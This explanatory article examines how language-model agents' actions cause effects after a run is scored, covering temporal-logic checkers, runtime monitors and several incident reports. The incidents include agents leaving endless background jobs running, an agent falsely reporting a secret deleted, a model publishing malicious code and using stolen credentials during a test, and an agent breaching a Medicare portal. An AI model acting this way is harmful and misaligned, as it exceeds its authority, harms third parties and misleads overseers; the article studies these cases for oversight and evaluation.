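# Delayed consequences of language-model agent actions after a run has been scored

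## What is a delayed consequence, and when is an agent's run over?

A delayed consequence of an AI agent's action is a change in the world that the action causes some time later, such as a payment reaching a bank account, a scheduled job starting, or a reader following the instructions in an email. Developers usually score an agent's work within minutes of its last action, before much of what the agent set in motion has happened. How much the score covers depends on what counts as an effect of an action and when the agent's work counts as over.

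### The parts of a run

A language-model agent is a language model that software has connected to tools so that it can act as well as write. The model writes a tool call, a structured request such as "refund this order, 120 euros". The software executes the request and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. A run, or episode, lasts from the agent's first input until the agent stops and a checker can score the run. The trace is the time-ordered record of the run's messages, tool calls and tool results. The checker, which may be a short program, another language model or a person, gives a verdict on whether the trace has a stated property. Scoring time is when that verdict (or, in training, the reward) becomes final.

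A trace can contain false claims about the world, so Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the trace from the outcome, which it defines as the final state of the environment at the end of the attempt. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Checking the outcome catches false claims, but it doesn't cover anything that happens after the attempt ends. For example, the guide's sample test for a refund agent checks that the refund has the status "processed", but the database can show that status days before the customer receives any money.

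Checkers often state properties in temporal logic, a notation for claims about sequences of events. Two of its operators matter here:

- **G** ("always"): G φ is true if φ holds at every step from now on.
- **F** ("eventually"): F φ is true if φ holds at this step or at some later one.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and checking agent behaviour, gives the example G(¬auth ⇒ ¬access), which forbids data access whenever the agent has not authenticated. A shop might want G(promised ⇒ F paid), meaning that a payment eventually follows every promise of a refund, but that payment may come after the trace has ended. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking tool-call traces, defines G and F over positions in the recorded trace, so a payment that arrives on Thursday has no position in a trace that ended on Monday.

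### A support agent at 10:04

Take a support agent for an online shop. A customer wants to return a coffee machine, and the agent deals with her request between 10:00 and 10:04. At 10:05 a checker reads the trace, looks at the database and passes the run. Four things are still open:

- a refund of 120 euros, due in three days;
- an email with return instructions, waiting in the outgoing queue;
- a webhook (an automatic message from one system to another) that will fire when the returned goods reach the warehouse;
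- the customer, who will act on what the email says.

The example shop is invented, but its parts are ordinary. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), a language model plays the customer and the agent changes orders in a simulated shop's database. The episode ends when the simulated customer issues a stop marker, and a program then scores it. The reward is 1 if the final database matches the expected one exactly and the agent's messages contain the required information, and 0 otherwise.

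The shop's written policy also covers events after that point. It promises a refund "in 5 to 7 business days" for a cancelled order, unless the customer paid by gift card, and an email on how to send items back after a return request. In the simulation, neither the refund nor the email has to arrive, because the benchmark's formal model changes the state only in response to an agent's action, and the agent takes no actions after the stop marker. The policy promises the same email for exchanges, but the published code for them only writes a few new values into the order record. This isn't a defect in a test of whether the agent chose the right database action, but a full score covers only the return request, not the return itself.

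### Call, acceptance, effect, discovery

An action involves four moments that people do not distinguish in everyday speech. The call is when the agent issues the request. Acceptance is when the receiving service takes on the request, usually with a reply. The effect is the change itself. Discovery is when a person or program detects that the effect has happened or has failed to happen.

A web server can accept a request without ever carrying it out. The current HTTP standard, edited by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke (2022), includes the reply code "202 Accepted" for requests that have been accepted but not yet completed. According to *2××*, a reference page on HTTP's success codes, such a request "might or might not eventually be acted upon", because the server may still disallow it when processing takes place. HTTP also has no way to send a second status code once the work is done, so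 an agent with a 202 in its trace will not learn the outcome unless it checks later.

Conversely, an action can take effect without a visible acceptance. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live* (2026) studies agents that trigger the same side effect twice. In one condition, the agents receive a list of reliability rules that begins with a warning that a timeout or a dropped connection does not mean the action failed. One tool in the study posts to a social network where a new post can take up to 3 minutes to appear in the list of posts. An agent that publishes, checks the list after ten seconds and finds nothing may well publish again.

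An agent can discover a delayed consequence of a different run. In Karta's *Task 3*, a scripted test scenario for customer service, the agent looks up a customer's return and finds that the refund has been processing for more than 7 days, which the script treats as a problem. The record left by the person or system that started the refund may show no errors.

An agent can close some of these gaps by waiting. *Learning to Wait* (2025) uses the term "Temporal Gap" for the difficulty of acting in environments where a call returns before its work is done and delays vary. It reports that language models can use feedback from earlier attempts to adjust their timing to those delays. The evidence comes from a simulated environment and from the first 12 episodes of each task, so it supports the idea more than it supports any particular deployment. Waiting extends the run until the effect falls inside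 it, which is practical for a job that takes a minute but hardly practical for a refund three days away.

For the support agent, the moments fall like this:

| | Call | Acceptance | Effect | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 10:02 | 10:02, the payment service confirms the request | Three days later, when the money arrives | When the customer checks her account |
| Email | 10:03 | 10:03, the mail service puts it in the queue | On delivery, probably within minutes | When she opens it, or when a bounce notice reaches the shop |
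| Webhook | 10:03 | 10:03, the warehouse system registers it | When the goods arrive, if they do | When staff look at the stock record |
| Customer's action | None of its own | None | When she follows the instructions | When a parcel turns up, or fails to |

The trace contains only the first two columns. All four entries are delayed effects, meaning changes that an agent's action causes some time after the call. A delayed effect that occurs after scoring time is an out-of-episode effect, so the classification depends on when the checker scores the run as well as on the agent. If the email leaves the queue at 10:08, it is out-of-episode for a checker that scores at 10:05 but inside the episode for one that scores at 10:15.

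### When has an action got away?

Engineers who build safeguards have to choose one of these moments as the point of no return. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds back an agent's outward actions until it has checked the task as a whole. The paper defines *commit* as the moment when a side effect becomes durable or externally visible and the system can no longer undo it automatically. A file edit commits when the system copies it from a scratch version into the real workspace. An external effect commits when the system sends it to a service, a user, a network endpoint or an API.

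On this definition, an action commits when it is dispatched, which is before most of the effects people care about. The refund commits at 10:02, three days before the customer has her money, and the webhook commits at 10:03, perhaps weeks before a parcel arrives. Whether the email has committed depends on whose queue it is in. Cordon holds outward actions in its own outbox until they are validated, so an email there has not committed. It has committed once it is in the mail provider's queue, even if nobody has received it.

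The choice makes sense for a system designed for control. Cordon can cancel an action until it is dispatched, but after that it provides only a record for audit and for compensation, meaning a later action that repairs the damage. Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that they had built to contain a risky effect. Plain execution committed the effect in every workflow, and Cordon intercepted it each time before commit.

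Under this definition, an effect breaks the rules if, at the moment of commit, it conflicts with the user's intent, the agent's authority or the policy in force. If the customer decides on the second day to keep the coffee machine, the refund goes out against her intent and the shop's interest. It still does not break the rules, because it was permitted at 10:02.

### Three meanings of "over"

"The run is over" can mean that the agent has stopped (10:04 in the example), that the score is final (10:05), or that nothing the agent started is still going on. The third meaning cannot apply until the refund has arrived, and there may never be a clear date when it does, since the customer can act on the email next week or not at all.

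In much research software these meanings hardly differ. *τ-bench* scores the agent as soon as the conversation stops, and by then nothing in its simulated shop is still changing. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents a method for checking each proposed tool call against rules about order and state. The method assumes that no other process modifies the state of the tools. If that were true of the whole world, nothing would change after the agent's last tool call.

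On commercial platforms, an agent can schedule work for later. Cloudflare's *Schedule tasks*, the documentation for a service that hosts agents, describes tasks that run after a delay, on a date, at recurring clock times or at fixed intervals. The service stores scheduled tasks in a database, and they survive a restart of the agent. They can do whatever a user's request can, including sending emails and writing data. If an agent sets up a daily digest for 8:00, its work does not end, in the widest sense, until somebody cancels the digest.

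The alarm also wakes the agent, so an agent that "has stopped" may only be idle. What it does after waking belongs to a new run, even though no person started that run and the old run's checker has already finished.

### What sets a delayed effect off, and who can still stop it

Delayed effects differ most usefully in their trigger, because the trigger largely decides who can intervene and for how long.

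With a **clock** trigger, the refund goes out on a scheduled date. Until then, anyone with access to the schedule can stop it, in this case the shop's finance staff or the payment service. Shutting down the agent does not stop it. On Cloudflare's platform, a program can list the tasks due in the next hour and cancel any of them by its identifier. If the cancellation fails, the sample code reports that the task was not found and "may have already executed", so it is unclear whether the request came too late or named the wrong task. If one execution of an interval task throws an error, the next still runs on schedule.

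In a **queue**, the email waits for its turn rather than for a set time. Whoever operates the queue can remove it until a worker process picks it up, and that window is short and hard to predict. Some queued work can be stopped even after it has begun. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live*, a software deployment goes from queued to running to succeeded in about a minute, and the agent has a tool that can cancel it while it is queued or running. An email has no running state in which the sender can cancel it, and once it is in the customer's inbox, the shop can only send another.

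**Another system.** The webhook waits for an event that the agent does not control and that may never happen. The shop can delete the registration, and the owner of the receiving system can refuse the message, but only if they know the webhook exists. The agent's developer may not have access to either system. Safeguards on the agent's side are also weakest here. Chen and colleagues say that Cordon may be unable to contain services that change on their own or tools whose side effects it cannot observe.

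Some delayed consequences depend on what a person does. Once the agent has emailed a customer, only she can decide not to act on the email. The shop can send a correction, but it helps only if she reads it before she acts. She may also ignore the email, misread it or ask a friend, so the agent's part in the result is open to dispute, unlike its part in the refund.

Effects with different triggers can also depend on one another. In the example, the webhook depends on the parcel, the parcel on the customer, the customer on the email, and the email on the queue. An operator who removes the email from the queue at 10:06 probably prevents the whole chain. By the next day, the operator has to contact the customer and perhaps trace a parcel. The refund is on a separate timer and goes out in either case unless someone cancels it too.

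## What have agents' actions caused after their runs ended?

Few people have published first-hand accounts of what an agent's actions led to after the agent had stopped. The most complete account describes a February 2026 laboratory experiment in which agents left programs running on their owners' machines. Two others cover incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed later that year. In both incidents, the harm followed the action quickly, and most of the known delay was in noticing the harm.

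### Work left running

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own virtual machines and email accounts, and access to a chat server. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The team let twenty AI researchers interact with the agents for two weeks and encouraged the researchers to try to break them.

The agents ran around the clock on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets agents act without a new request in two ways. A heartbeat wakes the agent, by default every 30 minutes, to go through a checklist, and a cron job runs a task at scheduled times. The team also lifted the default limits on the agents' tools and let people other than the owners talk to them, although OpenClaw's security guidance warns against that.

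One researcher asked an agent, Ash, to keep checking its files until they stopped changing. Ash waited about three minutes, found the files stable and stopped. The researcher then asked it to keep a timestamp in a file up to date and to watch whether the file went stale. Ash started two background scripts with no end condition, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and announced "Setup Complete!"

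Nobody was scoring Ash, but a checker that inspected the machine at that moment would probably have passed the run, because the file was fresh and the monitor was working. The researcher asked what would happen with ten such files. Ash mentioned wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop later, but left both scripts running and offered to build a larger version. The loops started at once, so their effects were delayed only in that they continued. Shapira and colleagues describe such leftovers as permanent changes to the owner's server. "Permanent" slightly overstates how long a background script lasts, since it normally stops when the machine restarts, but a scheduled job normally survives a restart.

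The researcher also told Ash and another agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. Published accounts of the exchange conflict. In the February version of *Agents of Chaos* (2026), it lasted at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and continued until the owner intervened. In the later web edition, it lasted about an hour on 8 February and ended when the agents stopped their own relay jobs.

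One hour is more likely to be right than nine days, because the web edition links to the chat log and to Ash's session record for that day, and 60,000 tokens would be low for nine days of steady conversation. The correction matters because two agents that stop after an hour are much less alarming than two that talk until someone shuts them down. In every version, the agents designed a coordination protocol that nobody had asked for, and Flux set up a job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

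A record that an agent scheduled a job does not prove that the job ever ran. OpenClaw's cron jobs often failed to run until an upgrade on 10 February, two days after the exchange between Ash and Flux. Shapira and colleagues also observed that the agents rarely created cron jobs unless their owner told them to. The experiment therefore shows that agents can turn an open-ended request into indefinite work, but it is weaker evidence that they tend to schedule work without being told to.

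A false alarm inspired these tests. An owner saw two agents replying to each other, apparently without end, panicked and took Flux down. It turned out that a person had been stepping in every few messages to keep the conversation going. The owner could not easily tell leftover work from work that somebody was still prompting, and tools for finding leftover work have to make that distinction.

### Messages, posts and memories

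Some of the experiment's late effects came through messages. The team told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it repeatedly answered emails it had already answered. The instruction didn't specify when an email needed no further reply. The team first asked the agent to devise its own way of tracking replies, and eventually restricted it to unread emails. Getting the instruction right took several days of deployment.

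A longer chain of events began on 7 February. A researcher had told Ash a secret, a made-up password, and wanted it to delete the email that contained the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with the researcher's approval it reset its whole email set-up and reported that the secret was gone. The owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website and had to reinstall the mail software by hand. A checker could have caught that failure immediately by looking in the mailbox.

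The rest of the chain came later:

- The next day, the owner asked Ash to summarise the previous day and post about it. Ash published an account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and so drew attention to the secret's existence.
- The day after that, acquaintances outside the laboratory told the team that another agent had put Ash on its list of "arrests", for stealing credentials.

The other agent had presumably read the post, although Shapira and colleagues do not trace the link. The accusation came two days after the reset. If the agent had read the post, the accusation depended on a new request from the owner, a second run by Ash and the behaviour of an agent the team did not control. No record of the first run could have contained any of this, and the team learned of the accusation only because somebody outside happened to see it.

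People reacted to the agents' writing too. Ash posted a document about its first week of sending emails in which it named six researchers without their consent. One of them complained in the public chat and rejected each remedy Ash offered, saying it was too small. Ash removed researchers' names from its memory files, agreed to leave the server and stopped answering other users, until its owner told it it could stay. The privacy breach was real, but the researcher was testing how far pressure would push the agent, so the length of the dispute is weak evidence of how ordinary complaints would go.

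An agent's memory can carry an effect from one run to the next. OpenClaw agents keep their instructions and memories in text files that they can edit. *Conversable Complexity* (2026), a later paper on groups of agents, stresses that agents' behaviour can adapt this way without any change to the model. In one test in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked two agents to remember all their conversations with her. Each started a file about her and added to it with every later exchange. The owner got no notice of the storage the files were taking up.

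### A software package that was online for an hour

Software that an agent publishes can act on machines the agent has never contacted. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, released on 30 July 2026, describes the best-documented case. Anthropic and a partner, Irregular, were testing models on breaking into fictional companies. Both believed that the test machines had no internet access, and the models were told so in their instructions, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online.

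In one run, the model Claude Mythos 5 published a package containing malicious code on PyPI, the public registry Python programmers install software from. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package in the roughly one hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. One was a scanner at a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The code passed the company's credentials to the model, which used them to get into more of the company's systems.

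Anthropic gives the length of the window but not the time of each installation, so each is known only to have happened within about an hour of publication. It is also unclear how many happened after the run ended. Some happened during the run, since the model saw automated scanners installing the package and took them for scripted parts of the exercise. The model itself carried out the later intrusion into the security company, so that also happened during the run.

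The case is therefore a poor example of an out-of-episode effect, but it shows how easily one could arise. If the run had stopped a minute after publication, the trace would have shown the successful upload but perhaps none of the installations. Mythos 5 did not choose the 15 systems and did not know about the security company when it uploaded the package. The registry could prevent further downloads by removing the package, but this did not help the systems that had already run it.

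Nobody at Anthropic noticed at the time. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began reviewing its own test records on 23 July, found three incidents by the next day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it had reached by the time of its announcement had not detected the activity. The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic does not say when the package run took place, so the time between the installations and their discovery is unknown.

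All of this comes from Anthropic's own account, which the company published while still discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic does make admissions against its own interest, including that live monitoring or a closer reading of the records could have exposed the problem sooner.

### Effect delay and discovery delay

The word "late" covers two different intervals:

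- **effect delay** = time of the effect − time of the call
- **discovery delay** = time of the discovery − time of the effect

An effect can have a long discovery delay and almost no effect delay, as happened with an Australian government website in 2026.

During an internal evaluation, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. On 18 June, US time, the agent gained unauthorised access to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the information it accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

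The Australian government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct most of the dates below. The last date is the day the government made the breach public. All dates are in Australian time.

| Date | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 am | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
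| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | The agency's security team finds the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces the breach | 97 |

The effect delay was negligible, because the agent read the files during the run. The discovery delay was at most 54 days for OpenAI, 84 for the agency and 97 for the public. The news spread slowly even within the government, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent its email.

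Each stage of the delay had its own cause. OpenAI found the access only because it had started a retrospective review after the Hugging Face incident. It attributed the month between finding the access and reporting it to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI then emailed a general inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. The agency had also missed the access, and Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it. They also quote the prime minister's complaint about OpenAI's delay. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and conceded that it should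 have handled its response better.

The two cases need different remedies. OpenAI found the access by reviewing past runs, so its records from June already contained the evidence. A better checker could have flagged the run the same day, and a faster procedure could have warned the agency in June. Neither would help with a refund that fails three days after a run ends. To catch that failure, someone has to wait for the outcome, predict it or record that it is still due.

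A long delay in discovery can cause further harm, even when the original effect was over in an hour. The agent had found an existing weakness in the portal, and the agency could not start fixing it until September. For almost three months, anyone else who found the weakness could have used it. OpenAI told the agency that it had no evidence of the model deleting data or establishing ongoing access, either of which would have made the delay more harmful.

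In response to the discovery, the government also set up a taskforce, and a minister asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer platform. These events came three months after the agent's action and would not have happened without it, so in a broad sense they are delayed effects. But they also depended on people finding out and deciding what to do. An assessment of the June run could include or exclude them, depending on how far it follows the chain of causes, and the Medicare records don't show where to stop.

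### How common are late effects?

These cases do not show how often agents fail. Shapira and colleagues state that they aimed to show that vulnerabilities exist, not to estimate how often failures occur. A single example is enough for that purpose, and their participants were looking for failures.

Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had gained unauthorised access to real systems, about one in 23,500. This figure doesn't measure the rate of late effects, because the six runs came from exercises that told a model to break into something, and most of the known harm happened while the runs were still going. The reviewers were searching for internet access, so they would not have counted a run for leaving a scheduled job behind. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", as quoted by Information Age, but it too was a search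 for misbehaviour by models.

The published cases also over-represent harm. Incident reports don't cover refunds that arrive on time or reminders that fire as intended, though such late effects are probably far more common. Harmful effects also go unreported if nobody connects them to an agent. Anthropic and OpenAI found theirs because an incident in July prompted them to look. These accounts also leave out faults that surface months later in code written by agents, because researchers study those separately.

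Delays in discovery distort any trend drawn from such reports, because the effects of the most recent runs have had the least time to be noticed. If OpenAI had counted its incidents at the end of June, it would have missed the Medicare access.

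## What does a verdict on a finished trace say about later events?

At 10:05 on Monday, the checker in the shop example has a trace in which the agent schedules a refund and no payment follows. The shop's rule is that a payment eventually follows every scheduled refund. The checker can treat the missing payment as a failure, as something that may still come, or as unknown. Each choice corresponds to a finite-trace semantics, a rule for when a temporal property counts as true of a record that has ended. The choices lead to different verdicts on the same trace, and the shop can't learn from any of them whether the customer will have her money on Thursday.

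Two properties bring out the differences (the arrow means "if … then"):

- **The payment property**, G(refund scheduled → F refund paid): the shop's rule in temporal logic.
- **The duplicate property**, G(no duplicate refund): at no step does anyone refund an order that has already had its refund.

A duplicate refund violates the requirement that no refund be issued twice, and no later event can change that. Logicians call such a requirement a safety property, meaning that any violation can be identified from a finite part of the trace. A missing payment doesn't conclusively violate the requirement that a payment eventually be made, because the payment could still arrive after the trace ends.

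### LTLf: the trace is the whole story

LTLf, or linear temporal logic on finite traces, treats the record as complete. Its operators F ("eventually") and G ("always") cover only recorded positions. In a trace with positions 0 to n − 1, F φ is true at position i if φ is true at some position j with i ≤ j < n, and G φ is true at i if φ is true at every such j. The logic suits records of things that end, such as a closed business case, where the absence of a recorded payment means that no payment was made. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, apply it to business processes, in which every case is expected to reach one of several foreseen ending states.

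Treating a record as complete can change what a formula means. In the earlier example of an agent that sets up a daily digest, the formula G F digest means that at every point in the record, a digest occurs then or later. On an endless record, this requires digests to keep occurring forever, but on a finite one it requires only that the last recorded event is a digest. Nothing follows the last position, so a digest has to occur there, and if it does, every earlier position has a digest ahead of it.

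### Weak, neutral and strong views

Chip designers met the same problem in simulation, where a test stops after a while although the circuit would have carried on. In 2003, Eisner, Fisman and colleagues, in *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths*, distinguished a maximal path, whose last state has no successor, from a truncated path, which may simply have been cut short. On a truncated path, an obligation may be open only because the test was too short, and a user may not want to count that as a failure. They define three views of such a path:

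- In the **weak view**, a property holds if nothing has yet gone wrong with it. Doubt counts as true, so F p holds on every finite trace, and G q holds if q is true at every recorded step.
- In the **strong view**, a property holds only if everything needed to establish it has already happened. Doubt counts as false, so F p holds only if p has occurred, and G q holds on no finite trace at all.
- The **neutral view** asks for as much evidence as a finite trace can reasonably supply. A trace can show that p occurred, so F p requires it. No finite trace can show that q will hold for ever, so G q requires only that q has held so far.

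The neutral view and LTLf give the same verdict on any trace with at least one event, but for different reasons. In LTLf nothing happens after the last event, while the neutral view leaves open what happens next and sets a standard for how much evidence a verdict needs.

Any property that holds strongly also holds neutrally, and any that holds neutrally also holds weakly. In the weak view, however, two contradictory properties can both hold. At 10:05, "someone will pay the refund" and "nobody will ever pay the refund" both hold weakly, because nothing in the trace contradicts either. Neither holds strongly. A pass in the weak view therefore does not mean that the money will arrive.

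Eisner and colleagues connect the weak view with hardware resets, which cancel whatever the circuit still had to do. Stopping an agent does not cancel the refund that the payment service is due to pay on Thursday.

### LTL3 and RV-LTL: counting the possible futures

LTL3 is a three-valued logic for records that are still incomplete. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024), in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations*, give the standard definition. For a finite trace τ and a property φ, the verdict is:

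- **true** if φ holds on τ followed by u, for every infinite continuation u;
- **false** if φ fails on τ followed by u, for every infinite continuation u;
- **inconclusive** otherwise.

An inconclusive verdict means the record so far neither proves nor refutes the property. A checker can't always work out the verdict on a compound property from the verdicts on its parts. "Either someone will pay the refund or nobody ever will" is true in every possible future, so its LTL3 verdict at 10:05 is true, even though each half is inconclusive. A different pair of inconclusive claims joined by "or" might well be inconclusive as a whole. Amjad and colleagues show that a checker can work part by part if it tracks sets of traces instead of single verdicts.

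The inconclusive verdict covers very different situations. If a shop goes ten years without a duplicate refund, LTL3 still gives "inconclusive" every day. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, propose splitting it into "possibly true" and "possibly false", and keeping plain "true" and "false" for cases where the future makes no difference. The widely used version of this idea is RV-LTL (RV for runtime verification, the checking of systems while they run). De Giacomo and colleagues define its four values for traces that will end at some point:

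- **permanently satisfied**: φ is true of the trace and stays true however the trace continues;
- **temporarily satisfied**: φ is true of the trace, but some continuation would make it false;
- **temporarily violated**: φ is false of the trace, but some continuation would make it true;
- **permanently violated**: φ is false of the trace and stays false however the trace continues.

The value combines the LTLf verdict on the trace so far with whether any continuation could still change that verdict. Once the execution ends, no continuations remain, so every temporary value becomes permanent. If an operator declares the shop's trace complete at 10:05, the payment property changes from temporarily violated to permanently violated, even though nothing has happened to the refund.

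### The refund at 10:05

| Rule | Treatment of the time after 10:05 | G(refund scheduled → F refund paid) | G(no duplicate refund) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTLf | Nothing more happens | False | True |
| Neutral view | Open, but only evidence that a finite trace can supply counts | False | True |
| LTL3 | Anything may happen | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| RV-LTL | Anything may happen, but the record so far gives a provisional answer | Temporarily violated | Temporarily satisfied |
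| Weak view | Doubt counts in the property's favour | Holds | Holds |
| Strong view | Doubt counts against the property | Does not hold | Does not hold |

The payment property is false in LTLf and in the neutral view because the agent schedules the refund at 10:02 and no recorded step contains a payment. It is inconclusive in LTL3 because the shop could still pay this refund and every later one, or the customer could never get her money. In RV-LTL, it is false for now, but a payment could repair it. The property holds in the weak view, where "eventually paid" holds on any finite trace, but not in the strong view, because nothing in the trace proves that a payment will come.

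The trace contains only one refund, so the duplicate property is true in LTLf and in the neutral view. Someone could still issue a second refund at 10:30, so the LTL3 verdict is inconclusive and the RV-LTL value is temporarily satisfied. The property holds weakly because the trace contains no violation, but it does not hold strongly because no finite trace can rule out a later one.

If the agent had issued a second refund at 10:03, the duplicate property would have failed under all the rules, and no later event could change that verdict. This makes a broken safety rule one of the most certain results a checker can report about a run.

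Both properties begin with G, so both fail in the strong view on every finite trace, even one in which the money has already arrived. A rejection therefore doesn't show whether the refund was paid. LTL3 has a similar weakness. If a developer waits three days and checks again on Thursday, after the payment, the payment property is still inconclusive, because the shop may schedule another refund next week and never pay it.

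A property that names the refund, F(coffee-machine refund paid), is inconclusive on Monday, and from Thursday on it is true under all six rules. If the bank rejects the transfer, however, the property never becomes false under LTL3 unless it includes a time limit, because the money could in principle still arrive.

### Two worlds with the same trace

No cleverer rule would remove the uncertainty about Thursday, as a short argument shows.

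1. Imagine two worlds that are identical until 10:05 on Monday. In both, the agent schedules the refund, the payment service confirms the request and the agent stops.
2. On Tuesday, in one world only, the customer closes her bank account. On Thursday the bank rejects the transfer in that world and credits it in the other.
3. The trace ends before Tuesday, so both worlds contain the same trace.
4. A checker that reads only the trace receives the same input in both worlds and must treat them alike.
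5. "The customer eventually gets her refund" is true in one world and false in the other. The verdict "true" is wrong where the bank rejects the transfer, and "false" is wrong where the bank credits it.

The checker can avoid error only by declining to answer. This is true of any checker, whether it is a ten-line program, a language model or a panel of payment experts. Guessing at random doesn't help. If a checker answers "true" to this trace with probability p, it is wrong with probability p in the world where the transfer fails and 1 − p in the world where it succeeds, so its chance of error is at least a half in one of those worlds.

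More data helps only if the data already differ between the worlds when the run is scored. If the customer had closed her account on Sunday, a checker that queried the payment service on Monday might have found out, but no Monday query can reveal a decision she makes on Tuesday.

LTL3 returns "inconclusive" in exactly these situations, where one continuation satisfies the property and another violates it. The continuations only have to be logically possible, so a future in which the payment service vanishes overnight counts as much as one in which it works as usual. Someone who knows that 99 in 100 such refunds arrive can do better on average by answering "true" each time. That is a sensible forecast for these refunds as a group, but it gives the run whose refund bounces the same score as the rest.

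The checker can still establish that the agent looked up the order and then requested one refund, for 120 euros, and that the service confirmed it, because these facts are the same in both worlds. When the agent stops, the checker can also determine whether this run issued a duplicate refund, but not whether anyone ever will, since a colleague or a later run could still issue one.

The checker can also give verdicts that depend on stated assumptions about the services. Suppose assumption A is that the payment service pays every refund it confirms. The definition of LTL3 can then be restricted from "every continuation" to "every continuation in which A holds". The world with the closed account is excluded because A fails there, and the verdict becomes "true, given A". If the transfer then fails, the conditional verdict is still correct, and the shop knows to re-examine A instead of the agent's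 run.

How useful such a verdict is depends on the assumption A. The shop can check A against the payment service's contract and past record. If the shop instead assumed that every promised event will happen, the payment property would be true of almost any trace, and a pass would give no information about the run.

### How AgentLTL treats "eventually"

Recent checkers for agents mostly use LTLf or something close to it. In *AgentLTL* (July 2026), a trace is a list of tool calls, each with a name, arguments, a result and a position. One example in the paper, G(search → F cite), means that a citation call must eventually follow every search.

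The framework can check a trace while the agent works or after it has finished. During the run, it adds each proposed call to the record and checks whether any constraint has become impossible to satisfy. If one has, the framework logs the problem, warns the agent or blocks the call, depending on its settings. A pure "eventually" constraint can still be satisfied as long as the agent is working, so the framework waits until the run ends and then checks whether the recorded calls include a citation.

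In AgentLTL, "eventually" therefore means "at some tool call before the agent stops", because only tool calls have positions in the trace. A payment that arrives while the agent is still running counts only if it appears in the result of a tool call.

According to the paper's appendix, basic predicates in such rules, like Called(cite), are evaluated over the whole trace and not at one position. Taken literally, this makes G(Called(search) → F Called(cite)) true even if the only citation came before the search. A shop that wants a confirmation after each refund would have to use one of the framework's ordering predicates or write its own.

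The checker turns its verdicts into a compliance score:

C = 1 − (total weight of the violated constraints ÷ total weight of all constraints)

Each constraint is scored as either satisfied or violated, so an "eventually" constraint that is still pending when the trace ends lowers the score as much as one that can no longer be met. The same score can be used as a training reward. An agent scored on Monday would then lose reward for a payment that isn't due until Thursday.

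*AgentLTL* reports tests on seven models and twelve workflow templates, with 360 runs per model in each setting. In the block-and-warn setting, the framework blocks a call that breaks a constraint but lets the agent override the block by repeating the identical call. Average compliance rose for five of the seven models in this setting. The soft-block setting, which ends a run after three violations of the same constraint, lowered average compliance for three models and raised it for the other four.

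Training had a larger effect. Compliance made up half of the training reward for a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. On workflow patterns left out of training, its accuracy rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and its average compliance from 0.63 to 0.80. This was the only model tried, so the result may not carry over to larger ones.

These experiments don't show how well the framework handles late effects, because the benchmark's tools do arithmetic on whole numbers and have no delayed effects. Its constraints concern branching, arguments, order and the number of calls, and none of the predicates listed for them uses "eventually". The paper excludes timing constraints from its current scheme. It also warns that ending a run in the middle of a transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state, so a checker that enforces its rules by stopping the agent may itself leave transactions unfinished.

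### Contracts that fail when the session ends

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, September 2026) describes a supervisor called ContrAgent. Its rules are contracts, each pairing an assumption about the agent's surroundings with a guarantee that the agent must keep. For example, a contract might assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data and require the agent to issue refunds only within the authorised limit. ContrAgent can check calls before they run or replay a finished trace.

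During a session, each contract has one of three values:

- **FAIL**: the agent has permanently violated the guarantee.
- **IDLE**: the assumption has permanently failed, so the agent is excused.
- **ACTIVE**: neither has happened, and something may still be owed.

A contract with the guarantee G(trigger → F response) and no assumption is ACTIVE after a trigger without a response, because a response can still come. If the session ends without one, the contract changes to FAIL, and that verdict is final. Xiao and colleagues use four-valued verdicts in the style of RV-LTL while the agent is working and LTLf once it has stopped, so "eventually" (F) again means "before the agent stops".

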